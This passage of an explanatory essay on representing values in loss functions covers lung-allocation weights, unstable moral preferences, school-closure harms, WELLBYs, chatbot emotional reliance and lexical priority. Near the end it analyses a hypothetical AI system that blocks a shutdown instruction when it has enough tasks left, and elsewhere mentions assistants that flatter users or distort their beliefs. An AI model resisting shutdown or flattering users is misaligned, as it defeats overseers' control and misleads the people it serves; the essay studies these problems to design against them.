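Sen called such preferences "nosy", and in 1970 he proved that they can conflict with even a small amount of personal freedom. His example involves one copy of a scandalous novel. A prude would most like nobody to read it, but would rather read it than let a neighbour enjoy it. The neighbour would most like the prude to read it, and would rather read it than have nobody read it. If each person decides whether to read it, the neighbour reading it ranks above nobody reading it, and nobody reading it ranks above the prude reading it.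 But both prefer the prude reading it to the neighbour reading it, so the ranking is circular.

The simplest remedy is to leave nosy preferences out of the loss. That saves the clinic, but it also discards parents' hopes for their children and everyone's views about fairness. Stanford's slides suggest overriding preferences only in certain cases, such as when they severely harm third parties or were formed under poor conditions such as fatigue. The neighbours' preference would be overridden on the first ground, but someone still has to judge how much harm is severe. And when officials ask the public which patients should come first, they want to know people's preferences about the lives of others.

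### Weights for donated lungs

The United States uses public weights to decide who is offered donated lungs. The Organ Procurement and Transplantation Network (OPTN), which sets the country's transplant rules, used to offer lungs first to patients within 250 nautical miles of the donor, so a much sicker patient at 251 miles could lose the offer to one at 249. In 2023, a single score replaced this boundary.

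Miller and Alcorn (2021), in *Establish Continuous Distribution of Lungs*, explain how OPTN's lung committee chose the weights. Researchers first worked out which weights would best reproduce the old rules: 81% for closeness to the donor, 10% for medical priority, 5% for blood type and 4% for age. The committee also invited the public to compare priorities two at a time, using the same method as Page's study of students. The 196 respondents wanted far less weight on distance and more on children, survival and patients who are hard to match. Only people from the organisations that collect organs tended to rank efficiency higher.

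Both sets of numbers are weights, but they measure different things. *A revealed preference analysis to develop composite scores approximating lung allocation policy* presents the first set mainly as a way to compare the old rules with what people think the rules should be. Those weights count distance eight times as much as medical priority, though nobody may ever have believed it mattered that much more. The second set comes from 196 volunteers, many of them with a professional or personal interest in transplants. The committee adjusted these weights after simulating ten combinations, so the final score doesn't simply follow the survey.

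OPTN's *Update on Lung Continuous Distribution Policy* (2025) gives the weights before and after a recent change, which took effect on 7 May 2026.

| Part of the score | Before | Now |
|---|---|---|
| Expected survival over one year without a transplant | 25% | 23.61% |
| Expected survival over five years after a transplant | 25% | 23.61% |
| Hard to match (blood type, antibodies or height) | 15% | 14.17% |
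| Under 18 | 20% | 18.89% |
| Has donated an organ | 5% | 4.72% |
| Close to the donor | 10% | 15% |

Quality of life isn't included. OPTN minutes (2020) record a lot of interest in it, but also a warning that it is hard to predict from the available data.

OPTN's board made the change because organisations were increasingly offering lungs out of the order that the score produced. It hoped that shorter distances would make the order easier to follow, so it raised the weight on distance and multiplied all the other weights by 85/90.

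The board also changed how points fall with distance. Under the old formulas, a patient 1,000 nautical miles from the donor got about 1.3 points fewer than one at 400. The gap is now 9 points, about seven times as large, even though the weight on distance rose by only half.

We can convert those points into days of life using the formula for urgency. If a patient aged 12 or over can expect to live d days of the coming year without a transplant, the points are now

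23.61 × (25^(1 − d/365) − 1) ÷ 24

Suppose a patient 400 miles from the donor can expect to live for half the year, which is worth 3.9 points. Another patient is 1,000 miles away and has the same score on everything except urgency and distance. Under the old rules, the more distant patient came first if they could expect to live for less than about 158 days. Now they come first only if they can expect to live for less than about 65 days.

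The Lung Transplant Foundation's *An Urgent Advocacy Update on Lung Allocation Changes* reports that the lung committee unanimously opposed the change because it was concerned that more of the most urgent patients would die waiting. The two directors of a lung transplant programme in Florida argued in a comment on OPTN's *Update on Lung Continuous Distribution Policy* that the change would harm older patients with scarred lungs. These patients already score lower on survival after a transplant and may need lungs from further away. Another commenter said that out-of-order offers had fallen before the change. The new weights lapse after twelve months unless the board makes them permanent.

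Efficiency may deserve more weight if organisations ignore a ranking that is unworkable. But the new weight of 15% doesn't reflect any new evidence that the public cares more about distance, so a weight in a working system can change for reasons that have little to do with anyone's values.

### Asking the same people again

A survey repeated with the same people can also give different weights, because people change their answers. In two studies that recruited 30 and 82 people, Boerstler, Keswani and colleagues (2024, *On The Stability of Moral Preferences*) asked which of two imaginary patients should get a kidney, and repeated some of the pairs in up to ten sessions over two weeks. In one difficult pair, the first patient would gain 25 years of life and had two elderly dependents. The second would gain 20 years, had one dependent, had waited two years longer and would be able to work more.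 About 63% of the answers favoured the first patient, and on average people gave their own more common answer 86% of the time. On three easy pairs, they did so at least 99% of the time.

Keswani, Cousins and colleagues (2025), in *Moral Change or Noise?*, ran a larger version with 404 people, who each completed three to five sessions of 60 choices. On average, people changed their answers to the repeated pairs 6% to 20% of the time, depending on the pair. The researchers also fitted a model to each person's answers from each session, and each person's models agreed less the further apart the sessions were.

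If the changes are random, a large survey can mostly average them out. Suppose 63% of people really favour the first patient and everyone gives the wrong answer 15% of the time. The survey then shows 59% in favour, which is a smaller majority but still a majority. An AI system that learns from one person can't average across people in this way. One kind of personal model had an error rate 16 percentage points higher for the 153 people who were least stable than for the 147 who were most stable.

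Some of the changes may not be random, however. The people whose answers were most stable relied on fewer facts about the patients as the sessions went on. They may have worked out what mattered to them, which would make their later answers better than their earlier ones, or got tired, which would make them worse. Keswani and colleagues conclude that choices alone can't show which explanation is right, and suggest asking people for their reasons, though this may also change their answers. In interviews for *Can AI Model the Complexities of Human Moral Decision-Making?* (2025), some people changed their minds while explaining their views on whether a patient's dependents should matter.

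In both survey studies, people changed their answers more often on pairs they found difficult. The formula for inferring utilities treats these changes as near-indifference, because it assumes that people waver when they care little about the difference. But someone may waver over two patients because each has a strong claim to the kidney. A tailored system that learned from those answers might treat the choice as unimportant even though the person thinks it is one of the hardest they have made.

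AI systems can be less stable than the people they learn from. In *Moral Competence Before Moral Content*, Libert, Prinzhorn and Henselmans (2026) gave nine leading models dilemmas such as whether to stop a chemical leak without a manager's approval. Rewording a dilemma without changing any relevant fact altered how often a model took a particular action by up to 99 percentage points. Even perfectly measured preferences would be of little use to a system that applied them so inconsistently.

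### Should AI systems aim to satisfy preferences?

Zhi-Xuan and colleagues think that better measurement wouldn't be enough. They argue that what they call the "preferentist" approach, which represents people's values as preferences and aims AI systems at satisfying them, leaves out people's reasons. Suppose a user always picks the shorter of two answers because they read on a phone while commuting. A system that has learned only the preference will also shorten its explanation of the user's cancer diagnosis. Edelman and colleagues make a similar point that someone's choice to put career before relationships looks the same whether it comes from ambition or from social pressure.

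Zhi-Xuan and colleagues also doubt that a single utility number can represent a person's values when the person has no rate for trading one value against another. Expected utility theory doesn't distinguish acceptable preferences from cruel ones, so it can't explain why an assistant should refuse to help a user torment a neighbour.

Preferences also change over time, which creates a further difficulty because an AI system may cause the change. *Constructive Alignment* (2026) argues that people partly form their preferences while using such systems. Suppose one assistant satisfies 70% of what its users want, while another persuades its users to want what it already provides and satisfies 95%. A measure based only on satisfied preferences ranks the second assistant higher. A modeller could instead use the preferences people had before using the assistant, but that would also ignore anything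 they had learned since.

Zhi-Xuan and colleagues propose aligning AI systems with standards that fit their social roles, instead of with preferences. A good assistant wouldn't praise a hopeless business plan just because the user enjoys praise. The people affected would negotiate these standards, and different systems could have different ones. *Position* (2026), a workshop paper subtitled "Align AI to Our Aspirations, Not Our Flaws", is more pessimistic about preferences. It argues that even coherent and locally legitimate preferences often lead societies into dysfunction, so collecting a wider range of them wouldn't solve the problem.

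The economist John Harsanyi held that the final test of what is good for a person can only be that person's own wants and preferences. Part of the case for this view is that rejecting it means letting somebody else decide, and officials or AI companies may be worse judges. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues themselves acknowledge that preference-based models have been successful in economics.

Preferences can also be about anything, including honesty. The user with the business plan might enjoy praise today and still prefer, on reflection, an assistant that tells the truth. On this view, we should ask people how they want the assistant to behave rather than which answer they like. This is a good reply to complaints about clicks and quick ratings, but a weaker one to the objection that some preferences are cruel, since a person may want to torment a neighbour after any amount of reflection.

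Role-based standards don't avoid the problem of combining views either. People will disagree about what a good assistant does, and if they rank the possible standards, Arrow's theorem applies to those rankings. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues would answer that the aim is to agree on rules people can justify to one another, rather than to add up their preferences. That may work for a rule against deception, but everyone seems less likely to agree on when an assistant should report a user to the police. LaCroix (2026), in *Relative Principals, Pluralistic Alignment, and the Structural Value Alignment Problem*, accordingly treats alignment as a continuing problem of government, in which institutions must decide whom a system serves and how people can challenge it.

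Developers can use both approaches. A standard such as "don't deceive the user" can be a constraint that rules out some answers, and the assistant can then choose among the rest according to the user's preferences. This assistant would still write in the style its user likes, but it would say that a business plan was hopeless even if every rater preferred to hear otherwise.

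## Psychosocial harms

Psychosocial harm is harm to a person's mental state, relationships or social standing. School closures and lockdowns could cause many kinds of it. A parent could vote to close the schools in an epidemic and still see their own child become miserable at home. Pupils missed lessons and lost touch with friends, people who lived alone went weeks without company, and families missed funerals. Some nurses faced stigma from neighbours who avoided them for fear of infection. Parents had to work and supervise lessons at the same time. *Assessing Psychological Impact of COVID-19 among Parents* reports that almost half of American parents felt more stress during the pandemic, rising to over 60% of those whose children were learning remotely.

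Epidemic models usually leave out psychosocial harms. Silva and colleagues say this is because the harms are complex and difficult to quantify. They can be difficult to quantify for several reasons. Suppose an eight-year-old's school closes for three months, and her grandmother dies during the lockdown. If nobody asks the girl how she is, a modeller has no data. A survey would provide data, but a child of eight may not be able to rate her own life reliably, so there may be no valid scale. Even with a valid scale, officials may not agree on how many points are as bad as a day in hospital, in which case there is no agreed way to compare her distress with physical harm.

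Some harms may lose their meaning when they are reduced to a number. If someone misses a funeral, a survey can show that she was sadder afterwards, but a score of 6 instead of 7 seems to leave out what was bad about not being there. Researchers can collect more data and improve a scale, and officials can decide how to weigh one harm against another if they are willing to make a value judgement, but it isn't clear what would capture the harm of missing a funeral.

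### Did closing schools harm pupils?

There is plenty of data on pupils' mental health, but most of it can't separate the effect of closed schools from that of the pandemic. *Mental health and quality of life in children and adolescents*, a review of studies that followed children over time, found a sustained rise in anxiety and depression over the first two years. Some of that rise would probably have happened even if schools had stayed open.

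Taylor, Cuadros and colleagues (2025), in *The unintended health effects of US COVID-19 lockdowns*, reviewed 132 American studies of lockdowns and school closures. Of 68 results on mental health, 63 were harmful. This evidence is weaker than it appears, because 84 of the studies only compared people before and after, and just four or six (the article's table and text differ) had a design close to an experiment. The reviewers also counted statistically significant results in the studies' abstracts, so a slight rise in worry counts as much as a large rise in depression.

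Better evidence comes from places where some pupils stayed at home longer than others. All German states closed their schools in March 2020 but brought year groups back in different orders. *The youth mental health crisis* (Felfe, Saurer and colleagues, 2023) uses this variation to compare pupils in different year groups within a state, and pupils in the same year group across states. A state's infection rate and other rules affected all its year groups, so they can't easily explain the differences that remain.

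In Sweden, pupils aged 17 to 19 moved to remote teaching while those aged 14 to 16 stayed in school. *Remote Instruction and Student Mental Health* (Björkegren, Svaleryd and Vlachos, 2024) compared the two groups' use of psychiatric care. *In-Person Schooling and Youth Suicide* (Hansen, Sabia and Schaller, 2023) compared American counties that reopened schools at different times. *School reopening during COVID-19 pandemic associated with improvement in children's mental health* (Harvard T.H. Chan School of Public Health, 2025) describes a similar comparison of 185,735 insured children in California.

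| Study | Ages | Measure | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Felfe and colleagues, Germany | 11–17 | Questionnaires | Each extra week of closure lowered quality of life by 0.107 standard deviations and raised depressive symptoms by 0.079; no effect on anxiety |
| Björkegren and colleagues, Sweden | 17–19 | Psychiatric diagnoses and prescriptions | 4.4% fewer pupils used care after the move to remote teaching |
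| Hansen and colleagues, United States | Young people | Suicides | Fell 25% in March 2020; returning to classrooms raised them by 12% to 18% |
| Harvard T.H. Chan School of Public Health, California | 5–18 | Diagnoses in insurance claims | 43% less likely by the ninth month after reopening |

The German pupils missed an average of four weeks more than the minimum. If the weekly effects add up, this would have lowered their quality of life by 0.43 standard deviations, a measure of how widely pupils' scores are spread. A fall that large would move a pupil from the middle of the ranking down to about a third of the way from the bottom. Over the whole first wave, quality of life fell by 0.82 standard deviations. Felfe and colleagues couldn't rule out that closures caused all of this fall, or that they caused less than a third of it.

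Part of the disagreement between countries may come from age. In Germany the effect was about twice the average among 11-year-olds and faded by mid-adolescence, so the German study would predict little harm at the Swedish pupils' age. The Swedish pupils could also still meet their friends, and their remote lessons generally worked well. But other studies found harm among older pupils. *The Association Between School Closures and Child Mental Health During COVID-19* (Hawrilenko, Kroshus and colleagues, 2021) found, in a survey of 2,324 American adults with school-aged children, that closures had a small association with worse mental health, which was stronger for older children. In Finland, *School and class closures and adolescent mental health* found that the odds of moderate or severe anxiety were 1.3 times as high among pupils aged 13 to 16 who had been through a closure. Both studies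 are less able than the German one to rule out other differences between pupils as the cause.

The Swedish and Californian results are harder to reconcile, since both studies counted contact with health services. Closed schools might refer fewer pupils to psychiatrists, which would make the pupils look healthier than they were. Björkegren and colleagues argue against this for Sweden, because emergency visits fell even more and there was no rebound in the 21 months after schools first closed. In California, any such effect would have made diagnoses rise when schools reopened, yet they fell. The Californian closures were much longer and included young children, which may be enough to explain the difference. The Californian children also lived in relatively well-off areas, so poorer children may have fared differently.

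The studies also disagree about which sex was affected more. In Germany, school closures harmed boys more than girls, while in California, girls benefited more than boys from reopening. *Newly recorded psychiatric diagnoses among 21 million youth* reports that after schools closed in Japan in 2020, new diagnoses of eating disorders fell by 28.8% among males and rose by 28.4% among females. These changes would partly cancel out in an average over both sexes.

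Whether a school closure counts as harmful can depend on the measure. Hansen and colleagues suggest that suicides fell when schools closed because pupils escaped bullying. But most pupils aren't suicidal, and many could have become lonelier and less happy at home. A loss function that counted only suicides would therefore favour closing schools, while one that counted average quality of life could penalise it.

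### Illness weights and missed days

An optimiser can't add a psychological effect of 0.43 standard deviations to days in hospital, because the units differ. One solution is to multiply the number of cases of mental illness by their duration in years and by the disability weights used for disability-adjusted life-years. Salomon, Haagsma and colleagues (2015), in *Disability weights for the Global Burden of Disease 2013 study*, derived these weights mainly from surveys in which respondents read descriptions of two people and chose the healthier one. Mild depression has a weight of 0.145, moderate depression 0.396 and severe depression 0.658. If school closures make 5,000 pupils moderately depressed for three months, the burden is 5,000 × 0.396 × 0.25, or 495 years of healthy life lost.

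Disability weights put depression and a broken leg on the same scale, but they miss distress that falls short of a diagnosis. A pupil who is bored and sad for three months without becoming ill adds nothing to the total. Loneliness and stigma have no weights because they aren't diseases, and a girl who misses a funeral counts only if she becomes ill. Respondents to the surveys used to set the weights were also asked who was healthier rather than whose life was going worse.

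The Hong Kong model instead used missed school days, which are easy to count and may be a fair stand-in for lost teaching. Mazrekaj and De Witte (2023), in *The Impact of School Closures on Learning and Mental Health of Children*, found a substantial learning deficit after closures. Missed days are a weaker measure of distress. Each one counts the same whatever the child's home is like, although the German effect on quality of life was 0.175 standard deviations a week in homes with less space than the median, compared with an average of 0.107. If the Swedish result is right, a day of remote teaching may even benefit some older pupils. Young and colleagues themselves describe the harms of closures as "largely unquantified".

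A count of missed school days also leaves out the effects on the rest of the family. Each extra week of closure worsened German parents' ratings of how well their family got on by 0.14 standard deviations. Calls about family problems to the country's largest children's helpline rose sharply, and kept rising among pupils who had to wait longest to go back. Calls about friends fell, perhaps because pupils saw less of them. Felfe and colleagues found no effect on parents' mental health.

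### The WELLBY

The British government has a unit that covers distress without requiring a diagnosis. A WELLBY, or wellbeing-adjusted life year, is one point of life satisfaction on a scale from 0 to 10 for one person for one year. HM Treasury's *Wellbeing Guidance for Appraisal* (2021) values it at £13,000 in 2019 prices, with a range from £10,000 to £16,000. Suppose closures cost 500,000 pupils an average of 0.4 points for three months:

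500,000 × 0.4 × 0.25 = 50,000 WELLBYs

At £13,000 each, the loss is £650 million. *How do you measure a child's wellbeing?* (Bahl, 2025) gives a 2024 price of £15,920, which brings the loss to £796 million.

If a fall of one standard deviation in quality of life goes with a fall of one point in life satisfaction, four extra weeks of school closure in Germany would have lowered pupils' life satisfaction by about 0.4 points. The 0.4 is an assumption, though not an outlandish one. Both the conversion and how long the loss lasted would need to be checked.

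Most of Hong Kong's kindergarten and primary pupils are too young for the question about life satisfaction. Bahl reports that it is unsuitable for children under 10, who make up about 11% of the British population. In *The C-WELLBY*, Parkes (2025) proposes a measure for children. Those aged 10 and over would answer the usual question, and researchers would estimate younger children's scores from measures such as happiness or behaviour. A point on a child's score would have the same value as a point on an adult's. This could include the youngest pupils, but a quiet child may behave well and be unhappy. For infants, Bahl thinks measures of health may be the only option.

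Even for adults, the WELLBY depends on assumptions about the scale. HM Treasury acknowledges that studies usually treat a step from 3 to 4 as equal to one from 7 to 8, and one person's point as equal to another's. Averages also don't show who is hurt or for how long. Each row of this table gives a loss of 50,000 WELLBYs, if later years count as much as the present.

| Pupils affected | Change in life satisfaction | Duration |
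|---|---|---|
| 500,000 | Lose 0.4 points | Three months |
| 50,000 | Lose 4 points | Three months |
| 5,000 | Lose 1 point | Ten years |
| 400,000 and 100,000 | Lose 0.75 points and gain 1 point | Three months |

In the first case, most pupils have a dull spring, while in the second, one in ten is desperate and needs immediate help. The last case could happen if closures kept 100,000 pupils away from bullies, and it suggests a different policy, since the school could deal with the bullies and reopen. A modeller could report the loss separately for each group and year, but most of the necessary data don't exist. For example, the German survey ended in June 2020, so it can't show whether the pupils recovered.

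The exchange rate with physical harm is also uncertain because the low and high values of a WELLBY come from two different ways of setting a price. According to HM Treasury's *Wellbeing guidance for appraisal background paper reviewing methods and approaches*, the low value is meant to be consistent with the official value of a QALY, while the high value comes from estimates of what people would pay for greater life satisfaction. More precise surveys would not necessarily narrow the gap.

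Suppose a QALY is worth £70,000 and preventing a death by closing schools saves eight QALYs. The pupils' loss is then as bad as about 890 deaths if a WELLBY is worth £10,000, and about 1,430 if it is worth £16,000. If closures prevent 1,100 deaths, an optimiser that counts only these two harms would close the schools at the lower WELLBY value and keep them open at the higher one.

Similar differences arise with much less emotive harms. When researchers priced sewage flooding outside the home for Anglian Water, the WELLBY method gave £16,375 per property and a survey of what customers would pay to avoid the risk gave £7,200. HM Treasury suggests the gap may be partly because the WELLBY figure came from people who had been flooded, while the survey asked about a hypothetical risk.

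Life satisfaction scores are especially poor at capturing single events. HM Treasury warns that answers will probably reflect a one-off event only if people are surveyed very soon afterwards. Within a few months, the girl who missed her grandmother's funeral may rate her life as highly as before. A strict welfarist could then say the harm was small. Her family might reply that she should have been able to say goodbye, whether or not missing the funeral still upsets her. Asking her sooner, or giving her answer more weight, would measure her distress better but would not settle that disagreement.

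### Guess or leave a gap

As with coercion, leaving a harm out of the loss function sets its value to zero. That is a strong reason to include a rough figure, because zero is also a guess, and for the pupils in the German study it is probably a worse guess than 0.4 points.

A rough figure can be worse than leaving the harm out of the model, however. If a modeller applied the Swedish result to children of 8, the model would count closures as good for their mental health, and the optimiser would close schools more readily than if the model had ignored mental health. Officials who see a figure of £650 million may also think somebody has measured the harm, when the figure's main input is an assumption. Silva and colleagues would prefer modellers to work with psychologists, teachers and parents to describe such harms in detail alongside the model's results. HM Treasury likewise requires officials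 to record effects they can't put a price on, and says these may matter as much as the ones they can.

Written descriptions of harms are easy to ignore beside a numerical total. According to London Datastore's *The Green Book 2026 updates following the 2025 review*, Britain's guidance on appraising public spending now stresses that no single headline figure determines value for money. People had raised concerns during the review that appraisal results were being read too narrowly. A written warning also has no effect on an optimiser that selects a policy automatically, so leaving a harm out of the total is safe only if a person reads the description and makes the final choice.

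Officials can sometimes avoid both problems by calculating how large the harm must be to change the decision. In the example with 1,100 deaths, the closures save 8,800 QALYs, worth £616 million. At £13,000 per WELLBY, keeping the schools open is better if closures make pupils lose more than about 0.38 points each on average. If every plausible estimate is below 0.2, officials don't need a more exact one. If the estimates run from 0.1 to 0.8, they know that the decision depends on a more exact estimate than they have.

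### Emotional reliance on chatbots

AI developers have run into the same obstacles while trying to measure whether people become too attached to chatbots. They have far more data than the researchers who studied school closures, because every conversation leaves a record, but these records don't show the rest of the user's life. A developer can see that somebody talks to a chatbot every night, but not whether they have stopped seeing friends.

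Questionnaires can fill part of this gap. Fang, Liu and colleagues from the MIT Media Lab and OpenAI ran a four-week experiment with 981 people, reported in *How AI and Human Behaviors Shape Psychosocial Effects of Chatbot Use* (2025). They randomly assigned participants to text or voice and to different kinds of conversation, then measured loneliness, time with other people, emotional dependence on the chatbot and problematic use. People who used the chatbot more did worse on all four. But participants chose how long to spend on it, so loneliness may have caused the heavy use.

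The effects of the assigned conversations are better evidence about cause. Compared with people who could talk about anything, those asked to discuss personal topics ended up slightly lonelier but tended to be less dependent on the chatbot. A developer who wanted to minimise both harms would have to decide how much weight to give each, and there is no agreed weighting.

In *Strengthening ChatGPT's responses in sensitive conversations* (2025), OpenAI estimated that 0.15% of users in a given week, or 150,000 per 100 million, showed signs of heightened emotional attachment to ChatGPT. OpenAI tries to distinguish ordinary use from attachment that comes at the expense of a person's relationships, well-being or obligations, but the difference is hard to judge from messages. Clinicians agreed only 71% to 77% of the time even on the narrower task of rating the chatbot's answers in sensitive conversations.

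OpenAI also tested whether the model responded as intended in difficult conversations about emotional reliance. An updated version of GPT-5 did so 97% of the time, compared with 50% for the previous version. Like missed school days, this percentage is a proxy. It measures what the chatbot writes, and a user could still become dependent on a chatbot that keeps suggesting they spend time with other people.

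User ratings may favour conversations that could harm the user. In *Who's in Charge?*, Sharma, McCain and colleagues (2026) analysed about 1.5 million conversations with Anthropic's Claude, looking for ones that could distort a user's beliefs or values, or lead the user to act against those values. They treated emotional attachment as one factor that makes this more likely. Fewer than one in a thousand conversations were severe cases, but users gave higher ratings to conversations with more potential for this kind of harm.

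Life satisfaction could mislead in the same way. Suppose a widower talks to a chatbot every evening for a year. His life satisfaction rises from 5 to 6, and he stops calling his old friends. He has gained one WELLBY, but he does worse on measures of emotional dependence or time spent with other people. Following him for longer might show that the gain doesn't last. If it does last, people will still disagree about whether losing his friends has harmed him.

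## Orderings of value that no single number can represent

Some value judgements order the options in a way that doesn't fit a loss function, even when officials know every quantity exactly. This problem differs from the widower's case, where longer studies could show what his lost friendships do to his well-being, and officials might even agree on how to weigh them against his life satisfaction.

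### Ranking a finite list

A loss function can represent any ranking of a finite list of options, provided the ranking is complete and consistent. A ranking is complete if, for any two options, either one is better or they are equally good. It is consistent if, whenever A is at least as good as B and B is at least as good as C, A is at least as good as C. Each option's loss can then be the number of options better than it, so four options with no ties get losses of 0, 1, 2 and 3. This works whatever the ranking is based on, even if a council ranks its policies alphabetically.

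Several judgements from earlier sections don't fit because they aren't single rankings of this kind. Voorhoeve's verdicts about helping the one, the ten or the hundred form a cycle, and North and South councils need two rankings.

The method has an obvious drawback. Somebody must rank every option before the numbers exist, which leaves the optimiser with nothing to do. A useful loss function calculates the ranking from measured quantities. When those quantities come in whole numbers, it can even give one value strict priority over another. If a hospital wants to minimise deaths, uses complaints only to break ties, and never gets more than 99 complaints, it can use

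loss = 100 × deaths + complaints

One death then adds more than any possible number of complaints.

Such a formula is easy to get wrong. *EvoIdeator* (2026) describes a reward for training a language model to propose scientific ideas. Each idea passes or fails nine checks, and the reward is meant to give strict priority to five primary ones, including feasibility. If an idea passes at least four primary checks, its reward is the number of primary checks it passes. Otherwise, its reward is the number of all checks it passes, which is meant to encourage progress early in training. But under the formula as printed, an idea that passes three primary checks and all four secondary ones scores 7, while an idea that passes everything scores 5. Counting each primary check as 5 and each secondary check as 1 would give the intended order.

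### Lexical priority

Lexical priority is an ordering in which no amount of a lower value outweighs any loss of a higher one. The name comes from dictionaries, which order words by their second letter only when the first letters match.

The hospital's formula fails if the higher-priority quantity can change by arbitrarily small amounts. Suppose a council ranks plans by the risk that a resident will die, and considers cost only when two plans have the same risk. Costs range from zero to £10 million. If the council rounds the risk to the nearest 0.001, a difference of 0.001 must outweigh £10 million, so the weight on risk has to exceed £10 billion. If it rounds to the nearest millionth, the weight has to exceed £10 trillion. Without rounding, there is no smallest difference in risk, so no weight is large enough.

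A cleverer formula wouldn't help. The economist Gérard Debreu showed in 1954 that no numerical function at all can represent such an ordering. The proof supposes that a suitable loss exists and derives a contradiction:

1. At each level of risk, compare a free plan with one that costs £10 million. The free plan is better, so its loss is lower. The two losses mark the ends of an interval on the number line.
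2. The expensive plan at a lower risk is still better than the free plan at a higher risk. The intervals for different levels of risk therefore never overlap.
3. Every interval contains a fraction, meaning a ratio of two whole numbers. Since the intervals don't overlap, each level of risk has a fraction that no other level shares.
4. But there are more levels of risk than fractions. All the fractions can go in one endless list, while Georg Cantor proved that no list contains every number between 0 and 1. So the loss can't exist.

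In practice, a computer can store only finitely many numbers, so some loss can always represent the ordering of the values it stores. But the weights may be too large to be useful. A standard computer number keeps about 16 significant digits, so once the risk term reaches 10^20, adding £1,000 to the cost leaves the stored loss unchanged, and the optimiser can no longer use cost even to break ties.

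### Is a very large weight good enough?

A very large finite weight gives the same answers as true priority when the options are few and their risks clearly differ, so many modellers would say they don't need true priority. It is harder for a finite weight to match true priority when the risks are very small.

A delivery firm can use a safe route, or a fast route that saves £10 but might kill someone. If its loss function counts a death as £10 million, the firm uses the fast route whenever the risk of a death is below one in a million. Lexical priority for avoiding deaths would always require the safe route. If the firm makes ten million fast deliveries at a risk of one in ten million each, it saves £100 million and can expect one death. A larger weight on death lowers the threshold but never to zero, so the firm would still accept a small enough risk of death to save £10.

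John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern proved in the 1940s that anyone whose preferences between gambles meet four conditions can rank them by expected value on a single scale. Lexical priority violates one of these conditions, continuity, which would require the fast route to be exactly as good as the safe one at some chance of a death. *Beyond Scalar Rewards* (Shakerinava, Ravanbakhsh and Oberman, 2025) studies preferences under which any chance of a disaster makes a prospect worse than every safe one. Building on a 1954 theorem by Melvin Hausner, the paper shows that two scores in order of priority can represent such preferences if the other three conditions hold. The first score is the probability of avoiding the disaster, and the second is how well things are expected to go if it doesn't happen.

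Two ordered scores solve the mathematical problem, but the choices they require can be hard to accept. In *Why AI Safety Requires Uncertainty, Incomplete Preferences, and Non-Archimedean Utilities*, Benavoli, Facchini and Zaffalon (2025) imagine telling a robot to take the car and fetch a coffee. Driving always carries some chance of killing someone, so a strict rule against killing might forbid the trip. If staying at home carries some risk too, the robot must choose the option with the lower risk, even if the two risks differ by one in a trillion. Exact ties between risks are rare, so the value of the coffee would almost never affect the choice.

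A rule that ignores any risk below one in a million would permit each of a thousand trips with a risk of one in two million, but forbid a plan to make all of them, because their combined risk is about one in 2,000. The philosophers Frank Jackson and Michael Smith raised this problem for absolute prohibitions in 2006. A finite weight avoids it because expected deaths add up to the same total whether the firm evaluates the trips separately or together.

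For most policies, then, the finite weight does better than strict priority, although it commits the modeller to an exchange rate between lives and money. Benavoli and colleagues defend lexical priority for a narrower purpose, making an AI system obey an instruction to shut down. If obeying is worth 100 points and each task is worth 10, a system with three tasks left gains more by obeying, but a system with 11 tasks left gains more by blocking the shutdown and earning 110 points. The weight on obedience would have to grow with the number of tasks. An infinite weight wouldn't work either, because every plan that obeys would score infinity and the system couldn't tell a good plan from a useless one. With two ordered scores, the system first rules out plans that disobey and then chooses the best of the rest.

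Benavoli and colleagues think this case is easier than a rule against killing because the instruction is clear and designers can prepare for its consequences. An example is a qualified pilot taking over from an autopilot. But if each task slightly changed the chance of the instruction getting through, a system that applied the priority to probabilities would put even the smallest change in that chance ahead of all its work.

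### Options that nobody can rank

A hospital has to decide whether families may visit dying patients during an epidemic. Policy A allows visits. Policy B bans them, which prevents 20 infections among staff. Officials know all the consequences and, after long reflection, don't think either policy is better.

They might conclude that the two are equally good. If so, any improvement to A should make it better than B. Policy A+ allows visits and also gives visitors free parking. It is clearly better than A, but free parking hardly seems to settle whether visits are worth 20 infections. If A+ isn't better than B, then A and B weren't equally good.

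Philosophers call this the small-improvement argument. Its conclusion is that the officials have an incomplete preference, meaning an ordering in which one option in a pair can be neither better than, worse than, nor equal to the other. No loss function can represent this ordering, because A and B would need the same loss, since neither is better. A+ would need a lower loss than A, and therefore than B, which would make A+ better than B.

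Some philosophers think that one policy is better or the two are equal, and the officials just don't know which. If so, a loss function could exist, and the officials could assign probabilities to the possible exchange rates between visits and infections. Wang (2025), in *AI Agents and Hard Choices*, calls this view a minority position and discusses a student of Jean-Paul Sartre who had to choose between joining the Free French and staying with his mother. The choice seems hard even if the student could predict exactly what each option would achieve, so it is unclear what fact he would be missing. A defender of this view can reply that he would be missing a moral fact.

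Others think such options are roughly equal. Ruth Chang describes a similar relation as being "on a par", which she counts as a fourth possibility besides better, worse and equal. The simplest way to encode rough equality is to count one option as better only if its loss is lower by some margin, such as 5. With losses of 20 for A, 16 for B and 14 for A+, A+ is better than A, but neither is better or worse than B.

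That works until somebody improves B as well. Policy B+ bans visits and gives staff free coffee, which still doesn't make it better than A. To count as better than B, B+ needs a loss of 11 or less, but that would also make it count as better than A. Changing the numbers can't help. If A's loss is at least as high as B's, any policy that beats B by the margin also beats A. If B's loss is higher, A+ beats B because it already beats A by the margin.

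Wang suggests using several weighted sums and treating one option as better than another only when every sum ranks it higher. This follows the philosophers Alan Hájek and Wlodek Rabinowicz, who explain such cases as ones where more than one ordering is permissible. The table uses two weightings of the harms to families and to health.

| Policy | Harm to families | Harm to health | Loss with 40% on families | Loss with 60% on families |
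|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 2 | 8 | 5.6 | 4.4 |
| A+ | 1.5 | 8 | 5.4 | 4.1 |
| B | 7 | 3 | 4.6 | 5.4 |

A+ is better than A under both weightings, but A and A+ are each better than B under only one. A large improvement can still make A better than B under both, as it would if A's harm to health fell from 8 to 6.

The officials must still choose the range of weights, and it's hard to say why 40% is permissible if 39% isn't. They also need another way to make the decision. Wang accepts that a self-driving car can't hand every hard choice to its passenger.

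A list of the efficient options, those that no other option beats outright, cannot replace this method. Wang points out that such a list includes both of two options whether they are equal or unranked. It can even include both preventing the Holocaust and eating a piece of cake, since each does better than the other on one goal.

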